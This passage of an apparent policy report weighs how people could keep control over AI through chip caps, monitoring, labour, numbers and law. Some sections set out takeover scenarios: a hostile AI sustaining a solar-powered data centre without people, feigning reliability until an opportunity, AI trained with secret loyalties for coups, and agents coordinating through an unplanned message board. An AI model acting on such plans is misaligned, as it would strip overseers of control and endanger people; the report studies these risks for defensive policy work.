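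An agreement between rival states would need still more, because each would have to verify that the others were not secretly training models. Sastry and colleagues note that training and everyday use look different from outside. A data centre serving customers constantly exchanges data with them, while one training a model mostly reads data stored on the site. But a cheating state could generate false traffic. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of more powerful AI, says in *The Closing Window* (2026) that methods of monitoring chips are still prototypes and demonstrations, and must become strong enough to withstand attacks by governments. If nobody trusted the monitoring, he suggests, states could switch off their chips and let rivals' inspectors confirm it. They would then lose the benefits of existing AI as well.

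### Making a model and running one

Limits on compute restrain training much more than use. Peter Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics chips to train, but that a cluster of only a few can run it. Training involves adjusting the model's weights over and over using an enormous amount of data, while a single conversation with the finished model needs only a tiny fraction of that work. The American limit of about 750 chips therefore seriously hinders training a leading model but hardly hinders running one.

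Controls on compute could still limit how much a finished model gets done. Suppose one copy needs eight chips. A developer with 100,000 chips could run 12,500 copies at once, while a thief with 80 chips could run ten. Ten copies might be enough to steal money or help somebody build a weapon, but they could not do the research of a large laboratory.

Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of dangerous models, because containing them afterwards would be far harder. Ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, and the weights of the leading open models, at about a terabyte, fit on a portable drive. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. If a dangerous model existed, officials would have to monitor even small clusters.

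Open-weight models limit how long control over use can last. The *open-weight lag* is the time between when a company first builds a model with some ability and when someone releases downloadable weights that match it. Estimates range from a few months to more than a year, depending on the date and the test. If the lag is nine months, a government that discovers a dangerous ability in a private model has at most nine months before anyone with a few suitable chips can use the same ability. The government could gain time by restricting open releases, but only if the other countries where developers release such models did the same.

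After a limit on training took effect, developers of open models could still catch up with the best private model built before it, if the limit allowed them enough compute. Governments would therefore have to impose the limit before anyone built a dangerous model.

### How a cap wears out

A *cap* limits how much compute anyone may use to train a model. It becomes less effective as researchers find better algorithms and data, because developers can then train an equally capable model with less compute.

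Suppose a cap leaves an actor with one-thousandth of the compute that some dangerous capability needs today. If the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year, the gap closes after t years, where rᵗ = 1,000, so t = ln 1,000 ÷ ln r. The table compares that time with how long it would take if the actor's compute could also grow fivefold a year, which is roughly how fast compute for the largest training runs has grown, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

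| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Gap closes under a fixed cap | Gap closes with compute growing fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 6-fold | 3.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |

The cap gives people almost four more years at the slowest of these rates and about six more months at the fastest, where better methods account for nearly all the progress.

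The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who looked at models from 2012 to 2023. The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one capability score. It estimates how much a model's score rises with extra compute alone, using three families of Meta models in which the training method stayed the same. The score rose by about 0.168 each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Leading models also gained 0.297 points a year that extra compute did not explain. To match that yearly gain with compute alone, a developer would have needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute. But the estimates varied widely across the three families, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

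The 60-fold rate is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It measures how fast the lowest compute used by any model to reach a given level of ability fell between 2023 and 2025. The average of the results, using subjective weights, is 60-fold a year, while the median is 16-fold. Its forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

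MIRI's figures measure how quickly other developers match what a leader has already done. The followers can copy the leader's methods and train a small model on a large model's answers, a technique called *distillation*. If a worldwide cap stopped everyone from building the large model, nobody could distil it, so the compute needed for new abilities would probably fall more slowly.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its best guess is 10-fold, with a range of 2-fold to 50-fold. In the example, the gap would close in three years at 10-fold a year, in ten years at 2-fold, and in less than two years at 50-fold.

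A cap might last much longer if most improvements work well only in large training runs. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was about 6 times more efficient at one scale and 26 times more efficient with 30 times as much compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that improvements that help equally at any scale made training only about 2.6 times more efficient from 2012 to 2023, or 9 per cent a year. If only those improvements counted under a cap, closing the thousandfold gap would take more than 75 years.

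It would be unwise to count on that. The experiments used very small models, so applying their results to large ones means extrapolating a long way. Researchers may also have concentrated on methods that suit large runs because compute was growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that a lasting limit on compute could lead them to develop better methods for small runs instead. A government that set a cap should plan for it to last a few years and be ready to tighten it.

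Chips also improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. An actor with a fixed budget would gain from that as well as from better methods, so at the threefold rate the gap would close in about five years instead of 6.3.

Governments could make a cap last by restricting the research that weakens it. Barnett thinks this might be possible because few people can advance the leading methods, so officials could keep track of them and interview them about their work. This would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and the researchers could move to a country that refused to take part. Restrictions on human researchers would also achieve little once AI systems could do the research themselves.

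### Smuggled and hidden chips

A cap also fails if people can get chips that inspectors don't know about. Smugglers typically set up a company in a country where the chips are legal, import them, relabel them and send them on to China. Shipments can range from a handful of chips to 10,000. A Financial Times investigation cited by Transformer found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips secretly reached China in three months. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, that would be 25,000 chips. By Barnett's estimate, a single buyer with all of them could train a leading model.

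American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In May the Senate passed a bill that would pay informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information (Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). The bill still needed approval from the House of Representatives.

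Smuggling shortens how long a cap stays effective. If the actor in the example secretly obtained ten times as much compute as the cap allowed, the gap would shrink from 1,000-fold to 100-fold and, at the sixfold rate, close in 2.6 years instead of 3.9.

Developers could spread one training run over many small clusters, each below the size that inspectors monitor. Companies and academic groups are improving the methods for this, partly for commercial reasons. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but they would then have to inspect many more businesses and universities. Governments might also cheat, by stockpiling chips before an agreement began or keeping them at military sites that foreign inspectors could not enter.

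### Whose lever it is

Control of chips gives leverage to a few companies and to the governments that can give them orders, mainly those of the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Most people have no say over ASML's exports or Nvidia's sales. In Mohseni's model, an elite that controls a chokepoint can stay well off while everyone else becomes worse off.

Some measures that make chips easier to monitor would increase this concentration. Barnett suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and letting them rent computing power from large data centres instead. Officials would have fewer sites to watch, but a university or small country would depend on a foreign company's willingness to keep renting to it.

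In a 2026 essay, the research organisation Forethought expects American companies to build superintelligence first, which would leave the United Kingdom, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan with little power. It argues that these countries should offer the United States chips, equipment and diplomatic support in return for access to the best AI. If the United States refused, it suggests, they could threaten to supply China instead.

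The threat might protect those countries from American domination but would do little to protect people from machines. Carrying it out would give another government the means to build the most powerful systems, and any later agreement to stop building them would have to cover that government too. Forethought acknowledges that strengthening these countries could intensify competition and make war more likely, but thinks they might use their leverage to press the United States and China to slow down.

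### Threats to disable data centres

States might also restrain one another by threatening to destroy data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country close to building superintelligence endangers every other country if it loses control of the system, and may be able to dominate them if it keeps control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, and a country that expects sabotage has less reason to start one.

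The possible attacks range from secretly corrupting a training run to bombing the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think such threats already shape relations between the leading AI powers. To make the arrangement more stable, they propose that states agree in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside.

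In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that this deterrence exists yet. Each government would have to believe that superintelligence was near, that a rival had noticed its project, and that the rival would risk war to stop it. Governments have often failed to act on much clearer dangers. North Korea, for example, built nuclear weapons, correctly assuming that nobody would go far enough to prevent it. It is also harder to tell when a project is close to superintelligence than when a country is close to a nuclear bomb.

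Mowshowitz also questions how much sabotage would achieve. Developers keep backups, so an attack might delay a project by only a few months. Secret sabotage could become harder as AI systems took over more of the work and checked it for errors. Missiles would do more lasting damage, but an attack on another nuclear power's data centres could lead to nuclear war. A government can make both kinds of attack harder by hiding its data centres or putting them next to homes.

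MAIM could delay the building of a dangerous system. But like other ways of shutting down a site, it would do much less against a system that had already spread.

Forethought suggests a related way to enforce a bargain over chips, which is to give American allies kill switches for data centres in the United States. The United States might promise its allies access to superintelligence and break the promise once it no longer needed them, which is the commitment problem described earlier. The allies could then destroy the data centres. The United States would have to accept foreign control over some of its most valuable property, and the allies would have to be sure it had no data centres without switches.

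### How well the lever would hold

Machines need chips as much as electricity, and for now the supply of chips would be harder to replace. Anyone can buy a generator, but so far only ASML makes the lithography equipment needed for the most advanced chips. Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature. AI might shorten that time, though it would still have to build and test factories. It would be easier to get round a shortage by using fewer chips, and an AI system that was good at research could work on that without building anything.

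People can count chips, inspect buildings and refuse export licences without AI. But they may need AI to recognise forbidden training among millions of legitimate tasks, and if the monitor missed such training, officials would think the cap was working when it wasn't.

The companies and governments that control chips also profit from selling them. Eastland reports that in 2025 Nvidia led a successful lobbying campaign, with White House support, against a bill that would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. The politicians now pressing for tighter controls mostly want to keep China behind. Their measures could provide the registers and location checks that a worldwide cap would need, but a government that restricts its rival's chips to win a race may be very reluctant to restrict its own.

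Controlling chips is too slow to stop a system that is already running on the chips it needs. It works best when started years in advance, when the danger is hardest to prove. Barnett warns that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training what a model will be able to do, so governments may realize only afterward that they waited too long. He recommends that they start tracking chips now and keep the supply chain concentrated, since they can do both before deciding whether to stop AI development.

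## Human labour and human numbers

Chip factories and power stations stop working if nobody repairs them. For now, people do nearly all of these repairs and most of the mining, building and wiring that AI depends on. Their labour is a lever for as long as machines cannot replace it. Human numbers are a separate lever, because a government or an AI system that no longer needed anyone's labour could still face billions of people able to vote, protest, withhold taxes or refuse to fight.

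### The physical work behind AI

Running an AI model and building its successors takes physical work in several industries.

| Work | What AI gets from it | What machines already do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining | Copper, silicon, fuel | Driverless trucks haul ore at some large mines | Blasting, repairs and most work at small mines |
| Chipmaking | Processors and memory | Overhead tracks carry wafers between tools | Install, adjust and repair the tools |
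| Construction | Data centres and power lines | Some surveying and earthmoving | Wiring, pipework and most assembly |
| Power-plant operation | Electricity | Software adjusts output | Maintenance, refuelling, recovery from faults |
| Data-centre repair | Continued operation | Software finds the faulty part | Replace the part, fix leaks and pumps |

A strike by a data centre's technicians would affect it within days or weeks, but a miners' strike might not affect it for years, because companies hold stocks of metal and installed chips keep working.

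### What robots can do in 2026

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That is about one robot for every 700 people in work worldwide. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, and the federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029. Traditional industrial robots work best when engineers design the whole production line around them, so they are little use for jobs such as mending a pump in a basement.

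*Humanoid* robots are roughly human-shaped so they can work in places designed for people. Nobody knows exactly how many there are. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000 shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists two rival counts: 19,100 from another research firm, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. Liao (2026) reports in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* that the head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 from China alone. That is more than Counterpoint's worldwide count for the first nine months, which Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) gives as just over 38,000.

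Few of these robots do useful industrial work. By Counterpoint's figures, more than 60 per cent went to entertainment, research or the production of training data, while 13 per cent went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to logistics, together about 4,000 robots in six months. Wang (2026), in *Humanoid robot production surges*, says only about a tenth of the humanoids made in 2025 were in real-world use. Carmakers that test humanoids usually have fewer than ten, according to DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*.

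A few trials show how well the robots perform:

| Trial | Task | Robot's time | Worker's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW, South Carolina | Load a sheet-metal part | About 50 seconds on average | Not published |
| ZhaoFeng, a Chinese bearing maker | Load a part | 35–40 seconds | About 15 seconds |
| A seat-belt parts line in China | Tap a hole | 12.9 seconds at best | About 18 seconds |

BMW's robot loaded 90,000 parts in eleven months but did the same operation throughout. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that humanoids slow down or stop when the task changes. ZhaoFeng's robots succeed more than 98 per cent of the time, but only after about 15,000 practice grasps, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. That rate is good enough for loading parts when a person is nearby to deal with mistakes. A robot that got each step right 98 per cent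 of the time would complete only about 36 per cent of 50-step repairs without an error.

The seat-belt result is a company's claim, reported in Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). The manager of another robot maker told Xinhua that humanoids can do single processes well but cannot run a whole production flow without people. City News Service does not expect humanoids to do wiring, welding or painting in car factories for at least eight years.

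The number of humanoid robots may be a poor guide to how fast AI could automate physical work. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* calls the idea of humanoids simply replacing factory workers "cartoonish", though it expects AI to transform manufacturing. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that for decades hardware has not been the main obstacle to automation. People began using remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material in the late 1940s, and later used them to build structures underwater and perform surgery. If an AI system could guide such machines as well as a person does, automation would not have to wait for robots with human hands, and could advance much faster than the record of factory trials suggests.

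### Robots that build robots

Robots that could do all kinds of physical work could also make more robots. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought described the resulting *industrial explosion* as a sequence of stages.

| Stage | Who does the physical work | Estimated effect | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People following an AI's instructions | Output rises about tenfold | Equipment may not keep up with the workers |
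| Autonomous replicators | Robots that build robots and factories | Robots double in number about once a year at first | One slow-to-build input could hold back the rest |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Tiny machines that assemble products atom by atom | Doubling might eventually take days or weeks | Nobody has built such machines |

The tenfold rise in the first stage combines several guesses. Good instructions might double what each worker produces, better management might triple what firms get out of their workers and equipment, and more people might move into physical work. The estimate for the second stage starts from American manufacturing, which produces about half the value of its own physical capital each year. If it produced only more capital of the same kind, that capital would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could cut this to a year or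 less. The figure of days or weeks comes from how fast fruit flies and rats multiply, so it is a guess about what physics allows and a weak guide to what engineers could achieve.

Binder reaches a similar figure for the second stage by another method. He uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work and the output went into building more machines. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If half the output went to human consumption, doubling would take 20 months.

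Growth would be slower starting from today's economy. Binder thinks output would take several years to double the first time, because there are few robots and few machine tools for making them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

Both calculations assume AI that can already do all the necessary thinking, so neither helps to predict when an explosion would start. Binder's tables also describe industries full of experienced people, but do not measure what those people know. A new chip factory can have the right machines and still spend months learning to make working chips. Governments could forbid such explosive growth, but Binder expects that some country would allow it and become far richer than the others.

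He also considers the possibility that machines never learn some tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers replaced in the other 19 could all move to that one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. He thinks somebody would probably have automated the last task too by then.

If these accounts are right, human labour will become more valuable before it loses its value. At first, AI would need people to build the factories and robots that later replaced them. Binder thinks even more people might work in factories during the boom than do now. Workers could then demand a lot, but only for a few years, and high wages would make them less inclined to stop work. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in this kind of growth even if they had lost the race to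 build the AI.

### Would the power fail without people?

Some people argue that an AI system could never get rid of humanity and keep running, because the electricity would soon fail. With the robots of 2026, that is largely true of the public grid. Gas-fired power stations need a constant supply of fuel, and somebody has to repair lines after storms, so most places would probably lose power within days or weeks.

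A single site could last much longer. An AI system that planned ahead might choose a data centre with its own solar panels and batteries, store spare parts there and switch off everything it did not need. If the site started with 100,000 chips, and a tenth of those still working failed each year without being replaced, about 59,000 would be left after five years and 35,000 after ten. Pumps and power equipment might fail sooner, but a few dozen capable robots could perhaps replace them with the stored spares.

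To last indefinitely, the machines would also have to make new chips. This means running a chip factory and its suppliers of very pure silicon, water and chemicals, which is far harder than keeping one site running. Whether a system could learn to do this in time depends on how quickly it could improve its robots with the chips it had left. An AI system in 2026 that cared about its own future would have a strong reason to keep people working, but that reason would weaken as robots learned to do more jobs.

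Even now, AI's dependence on human labour protects fewer people than it seems to. If an AI needed 10 million people to run the supply chain for chips and electricity, that would be about one person in 800. Those workers would need farmers and doctors, but far fewer than eight billion of them.

### Why needing workers does not give workers leverage

Suppose an AI system needs 200 technicians, and 10,000 people in the region can do the job. A boycott will work only if more than 9,800 of them refuse, because the system can hire any 200. A technician who refuses loses a wage and changes nothing unless almost everyone else refuses. The technicians are in the same position as the competing ore sellers in Mohseni's model. They might not even know they were working for an AI, since the instructions and the pay could come through an ordinary company.

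Unions try to solve this problem by getting many workers to act as one seller, but a strike can fail if the employer has another way to get the work done. In August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike, although the law barred federal employees from striking. President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and staff who had stayed at work kept much of the traffic moving.

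Workers with rare skills are in a stronger position. Engineers who service advanced lithography machines would take years to replace, and chip factories would suffer if they all refused to work. But this power would belong to a small group, and an employer could try to buy its members off.

Forethought is more hopeful about what countries could gain from their workers. To create value, AI has to be combined with things such as factories, physical labour, expert knowledge and supplier relationships. Companies that sell a general-purpose technology often capture only a small part of the value it creates. If several AI companies competed on price, much of the gain could go to countries that supplied the labour and factories. A government can also bargain on behalf of all its workers, which would give the country leverage over AI companies. Its leverage over the machines themselves would last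 only until robots could do the work.

### Infrastructure that people hand over

People might put an AI system in charge of physical infrastructure long before robots could maintain that infrastructure. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* argues that companies and governments will connect the best available AI to anything it improves. A system powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the best available, so it would already be running much of the economy.

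The essay imagines two investment firms with equally good AI. One employs a team to check every recommendation, while the other follows its AI blindly and so makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day. If the AI is reliably better than human traders, the second firm earns much more. MIRI expects the same pressure to drop human checks wherever AI gives better results than people can achieve or understand.

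Each improvement also makes it harder to go back. If a hospital saves 100 lives a week without AI and 200 with it, removing the AI would restore a standard that was recently acceptable, but to the public it would look like letting 100 patients die every week. According to the essay, even small, harmless shutdowns meet resistance. After Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting electricity nationwide for two minutes in his honour. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so President Hoover asked people to dim their lights for one minute instead.

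MIRI's trading example depends on the AI being reliable. In 2012 faulty software lost the trading firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes and nearly destroyed it. Losses like that give companies reason to keep checking their AI systems, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to. But that reason weakens when an AI makes few mistakes for years, and a hostile AI waiting for a better opportunity would also make few mistakes.

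Handing infrastructure over to machines can weaken labour as a lever of human power even if no robot replaces anyone, because the staff who know how to run it by hand eventually retire.

### What numbers have bought people

Ordinary people have had power over their rulers partly because rulers needed so many of them. A government had to tax their work and recruit its army from their families. Workers could stop production by striking, and in democracies voters could remove the government.

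Officials and soldiers could also refuse orders. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Workers began a general strike, many civil servants refused to cooperate, and Kapp gave up within days. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow had tanks on the streets, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Kapp could not have replaced Berlin's workers and civil servants in a week, but somebody with enough capable AI systems might be able to.

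Binder argues that an automated economy could build weapons without workers and would need fewer and fewer soldiers to use them, so a small country with many robots could defeat a much more populous one that had none. He also argues that citizens who supplied neither taxes nor soldiers would lose their leverage over the state. He compares this with states that depend on oil revenue, whose rulers can often ignore their people.

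Norway is a partial counterexample. It was already a stable democracy when it discovered large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one, so institutions can survive a change in where a government's money comes from. But Norway's government still taxes its citizens heavily and could not run the country without their work, so it has never faced the situation Binder describes.

### Wages when machines can do all the work

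The economist Pascual Restrepo examines AI's long-run effect on pay in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes *bottleneck* work, which the economy needs in order to grow, from *accessory* work, which it can grow without. Live performance might be accessory, for example, while producing energy is a bottleneck. In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the accessory work.

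People's wages then depend on what it would cost a machine to do the same job. If AI could do an hour of bookkeeping with $3 worth of computing, an employer would have no reason to pay a human bookkeeper more than $3 an hour. Wages would not necessarily fall below today's level, since computing power that could do a skilled job might be expensive. But labour's share of total income would approach zero as the economy grew. If total wages stayed at 50 units while the economy grew from 100 units to 10,000, labour's share would drop from 50 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

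A fall in labour's share of income matters more for workers' leverage than a fall in wages. In the first economy, a general strike would threaten at least half of all income. In the second, workers might be just as well paid, but if they all stopped work, the economy would lose only about 0.5 per cent of its output. That loss also roughly matches dependence on people as defined in Mohseni's model.

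Restrepo's conclusion would fail if growth needed even one thing that only people could supply. Everything else would become abundant, and the scarce human contribution could become very valuable. A law could create such a bottleneck, for example by requiring a person to approve every new power station. People would then have leverage for as long as they could enforce the law.

### Losing influence gradually

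*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without any AI system rebelling. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, govern and create. If AI can do these things better or more cheaply, that reason disappears, and each institution that becomes less responsive to human interests can make the others less responsive too.

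For example, companies that replace their workers with AI stop paying them wages. People then have less to spend, so companies respond less to what they want. The government comes to rely on taxes from AI companies, which gives those companies more political influence. AI systems also produce more of the news and entertainment that shape voters' opinions, so voters may not object. Everyone involved could be acting sensibly and legally, and there might be no single moment when people saw a reason to resist.

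The best objection is that people would have AI of their own. A loyal assistant could explain to its user what was happening, find allies and help to organise a campaign. Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning each AI system with its user would not be enough, because anyone who held back would still lose out to competitors. A loyal assistant might advise a shopkeeper to replace her staff because her rivals were doing so, and give every other shopkeeper the same advice. Personal assistants would help more if they made it easier for people to reach and keep agreements, but it is too early to know whether they will.

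### Seizing power with few helpers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, deals with a faster way for most people to lose power. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse. AI could do their work instead, and the report identifies three ways this could help a small group:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obeyed that leader alone.
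- **Secret loyalty.** A developer could train a system to serve the developer's interests while it appeared to serve the customer. Armies or ministries might then install it without knowing.
- **Exclusive access.** The few people who controlled the most capable AI could use it to plan a coup, break into military computers or design weapons that nobody else had.

The report recommends training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the best systems.

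Replacing soldiers with AI could make coups harder. Human soldiers sometimes obey illegal orders because they are afraid or expect a reward, and a well-trained AI would have no family to threaten. But whoever controls an AI system may be able to retrain it, while a commander cannot quickly change a soldier's conscience. The protection would therefore depend on who could change the system and who could check the changes. For now, robots struggle to load unfamiliar car parts and cannot occupy a city, so in 2026 anyone planning a coup would still need soldiers, although AI could already replace some of the planners and clerks.

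### How many AI workers there could be

Figures for power and chips suggest that people may not outnumber the machines for long. If three quarters of the 946 megawatts at xAI's Colossus 2 reaches the chips, and a rack of 72 chips uses 120 kilowatts, the site could run about 430,000 chips.

The number of agents each chip could run depends on the model. Language models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Suppose a model uses 100 billion of its weights for each token. At about two calculations per weight, each token takes 200 billion calculations. A recent chip can do roughly 2.5 million billion calculations a second. If it achieves a fifth of that in practice, it can produce 2,500 tokens a second. That is enough for 100 agents each producing 25 tokens a second, several times faster than a person talks. A larger model, or one that had to keep long documents in memory,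 might allow only ten agents per chip.

The table compares Colossus 2 with the 50 gigawatts that AI might use by 2030. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, so the last column counts each agent as 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks.

| Power | Agents per chip | Agents at once | Equivalent in 40-hour workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 946 megawatts | 10 | 4.3 million | 18 million |
| 946 megawatts | 100 | 43 million | 180 million |
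| 50 gigawatts | 10 | 225 million | 950 million |
| 50 gigawatts | 100 | 2.3 billion | 9.5 billion |

About 3.6 billion people have jobs. By this estimate, AI agents in 2030 could work between 0.25 and 2.5 times as many hours as all of them combined. That is much higher than the earlier example of one copy per eight chips would suggest, because each loaded copy of the weights can run many agents at once. The estimate leaves out better chips, which would raise the numbers, and training and research, which would lower them by taking up many of the chips. It also counts only time spent thinking. An agent that makes a mistake every few hours cannot replace a worker, and none of these agents can do physical work.

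Copies of the same model may also coordinate more easily than people do. They have the same weights, so they are likely to have similar goals, and they can exchange a long document in less than a second. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents worked together through a message board that nobody had meant to give them. People need meetings, leaders and trust to coordinate, and many will disagree about whether there is any danger.

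People have one advantage over AI systems because they differ so much from one another. A trick that fools one copy of a model will probably fool all the others, and the developer can retrain every copy together, but nobody can do either to eight billion people. AI systems from rival companies, or copies with conflicting instructions, might also work against each other. People can exploit these weaknesses only while they control the training and can read the messages that AI agents send.

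### The five questions for labour

AI systems depend on human labour more than almost anything else people supply, because robots cannot yet replace most of it. If one worker refuses, they can usually find another, so a refusal matters only when workers act together or have rare skills. This dependence will shrink as robots improve. Fortune (2026) reports a forecast that shipments of advanced robots could pass a million a year by the early 2030s. That would still be tiny compared with the human workforce, but it might be enough to run the few sites most important to a hostile system.

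Workers can stop work without help from machines, but organising a strike is harder if AI systems run the messaging services and can identify the organisers. Local technicians could shut down a dangerous site in time, while miners and builders could only delay the next one.

Most workers cannot afford to strike for long, but somebody else could pay them. Supporting the 10,000 technicians in the earlier example at $1,000 each a week would cost $10 million a week, which is very little for a government that wanted to stop a dangerous system. The government would first have to recognise the danger, and then persuade nearly all the technicians to strike, including those whom the AI's owner offered double pay.

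### The five questions for numbers

Rulers still need large numbers of people, but a hostile AI system would have less need for their votes or taxes. People might still be able to threaten it with sabotage. In April 2013 unknown gunmen disabled 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California, in less than 20 minutes. Operators prevented a blackout by bringing in power from elsewhere. The damage from thousands of such attacks would be much harder to repair, but the attacks would also cut off hospitals and homes, and armed drones might one day guard the sites.

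Rulers can replace human cooperation only when they have AI that can administer a country and robots that can police it. They could start with the office work, since software is further ahead than robots. Civil servants may therefore lose the power to obstruct a coup before soldiers do.

Crowds can gather without AI, but people increasingly learn what is happening through systems that AI could manipulate. A general strike ended Kapp's 1920 coup within days because everybody could see that he had seized the German capital. People who lost influence gradually would have no such signal. Voters could change the law earlier, provided they recognised the problem while governments still depended on them.

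The main weakness of relying on numbers is that people may be unwilling to act. Each person who joins a protest risks injury or arrest and adds very little to its chance of success. Many people would also be living comfortably on what AI produced, and some would expect the new rulers to reward them. Numbers are most useful when people already belong to organisations they trust, such as unions, churches and parties, because they can then expect other members to act with them.

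## Legal authority and property rights

Cutting off a data centre, refusing an export licence and raiding a smuggler's warehouse all depend on somebody giving an order that other people obey. Law settles who may give such orders. It also protects people, letting a frail pensioner keep her house when a stronger neighbour wants it. In 2026 the American government used the law to take a leading AI model away from its users. It is much less certain that law could protect people living among machines that out-think them.

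### A model withdrawn in one evening

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order from the American government at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June 2026 to stop every foreign national from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it disabled both models for all customers and announced this the same day. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

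The Department of Commerce issued the order under export-control law, which normally restricts the sale of weapons and sensitive technology to other countries. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for businesses, describes it as the first known use of such controls against a particular frontier model. Officials had apparently learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said that their letter gave no details, that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and that other public models could find the same flaws. The company had just lost its best product, so its account may be biased. It obeyed the order despite its objections.

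A government can therefore remove a frontier model from public use within hours, even when the developer objects. The June order took effect much faster than the response to the Hugging Face attack a month later because nobody had to trace the models. Officials knew which company ran them, and its offices, bank accounts and executives were within reach of the courts.

The episode is no evidence that law can bind a machine that refuses to comply. Commerce gave its order to Anthropic, and Anthropic's staff carried it out. If a thief had been running a copy of Fable 5 on other computers, the order would not have stopped that copy.

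The order also affected American customers, who were not its target. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government did not demand a general shutdown, but that these customers lost the models along with everyone else. Some had built Fable 5 into their own software and had to find every place where their code called it. They could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model not covered by the order, if they had already checked that it could do the work.

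*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules about when to use it. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set out in statute, with clear standards and technical evidence.

### The powers that lawmakers proposed

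Several proposals in 2026 would have created such a process. They differ most in who holds the switch.

| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers it | What the law would enforce | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A system escapes control, or its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage | Orders to slow, suspend or shut down a model, backed by daily fines | In committee |
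| AI Emergency Button Act (US Senate) | The company | The company's own judgement | A duty to build a switch | Stalled after an objection on 16 September |
| California's recommendations | State officials, if the company fails to act | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk that people will lose control | An immediate order, which the company can challenge in court | No force unless the legislature passes a law |

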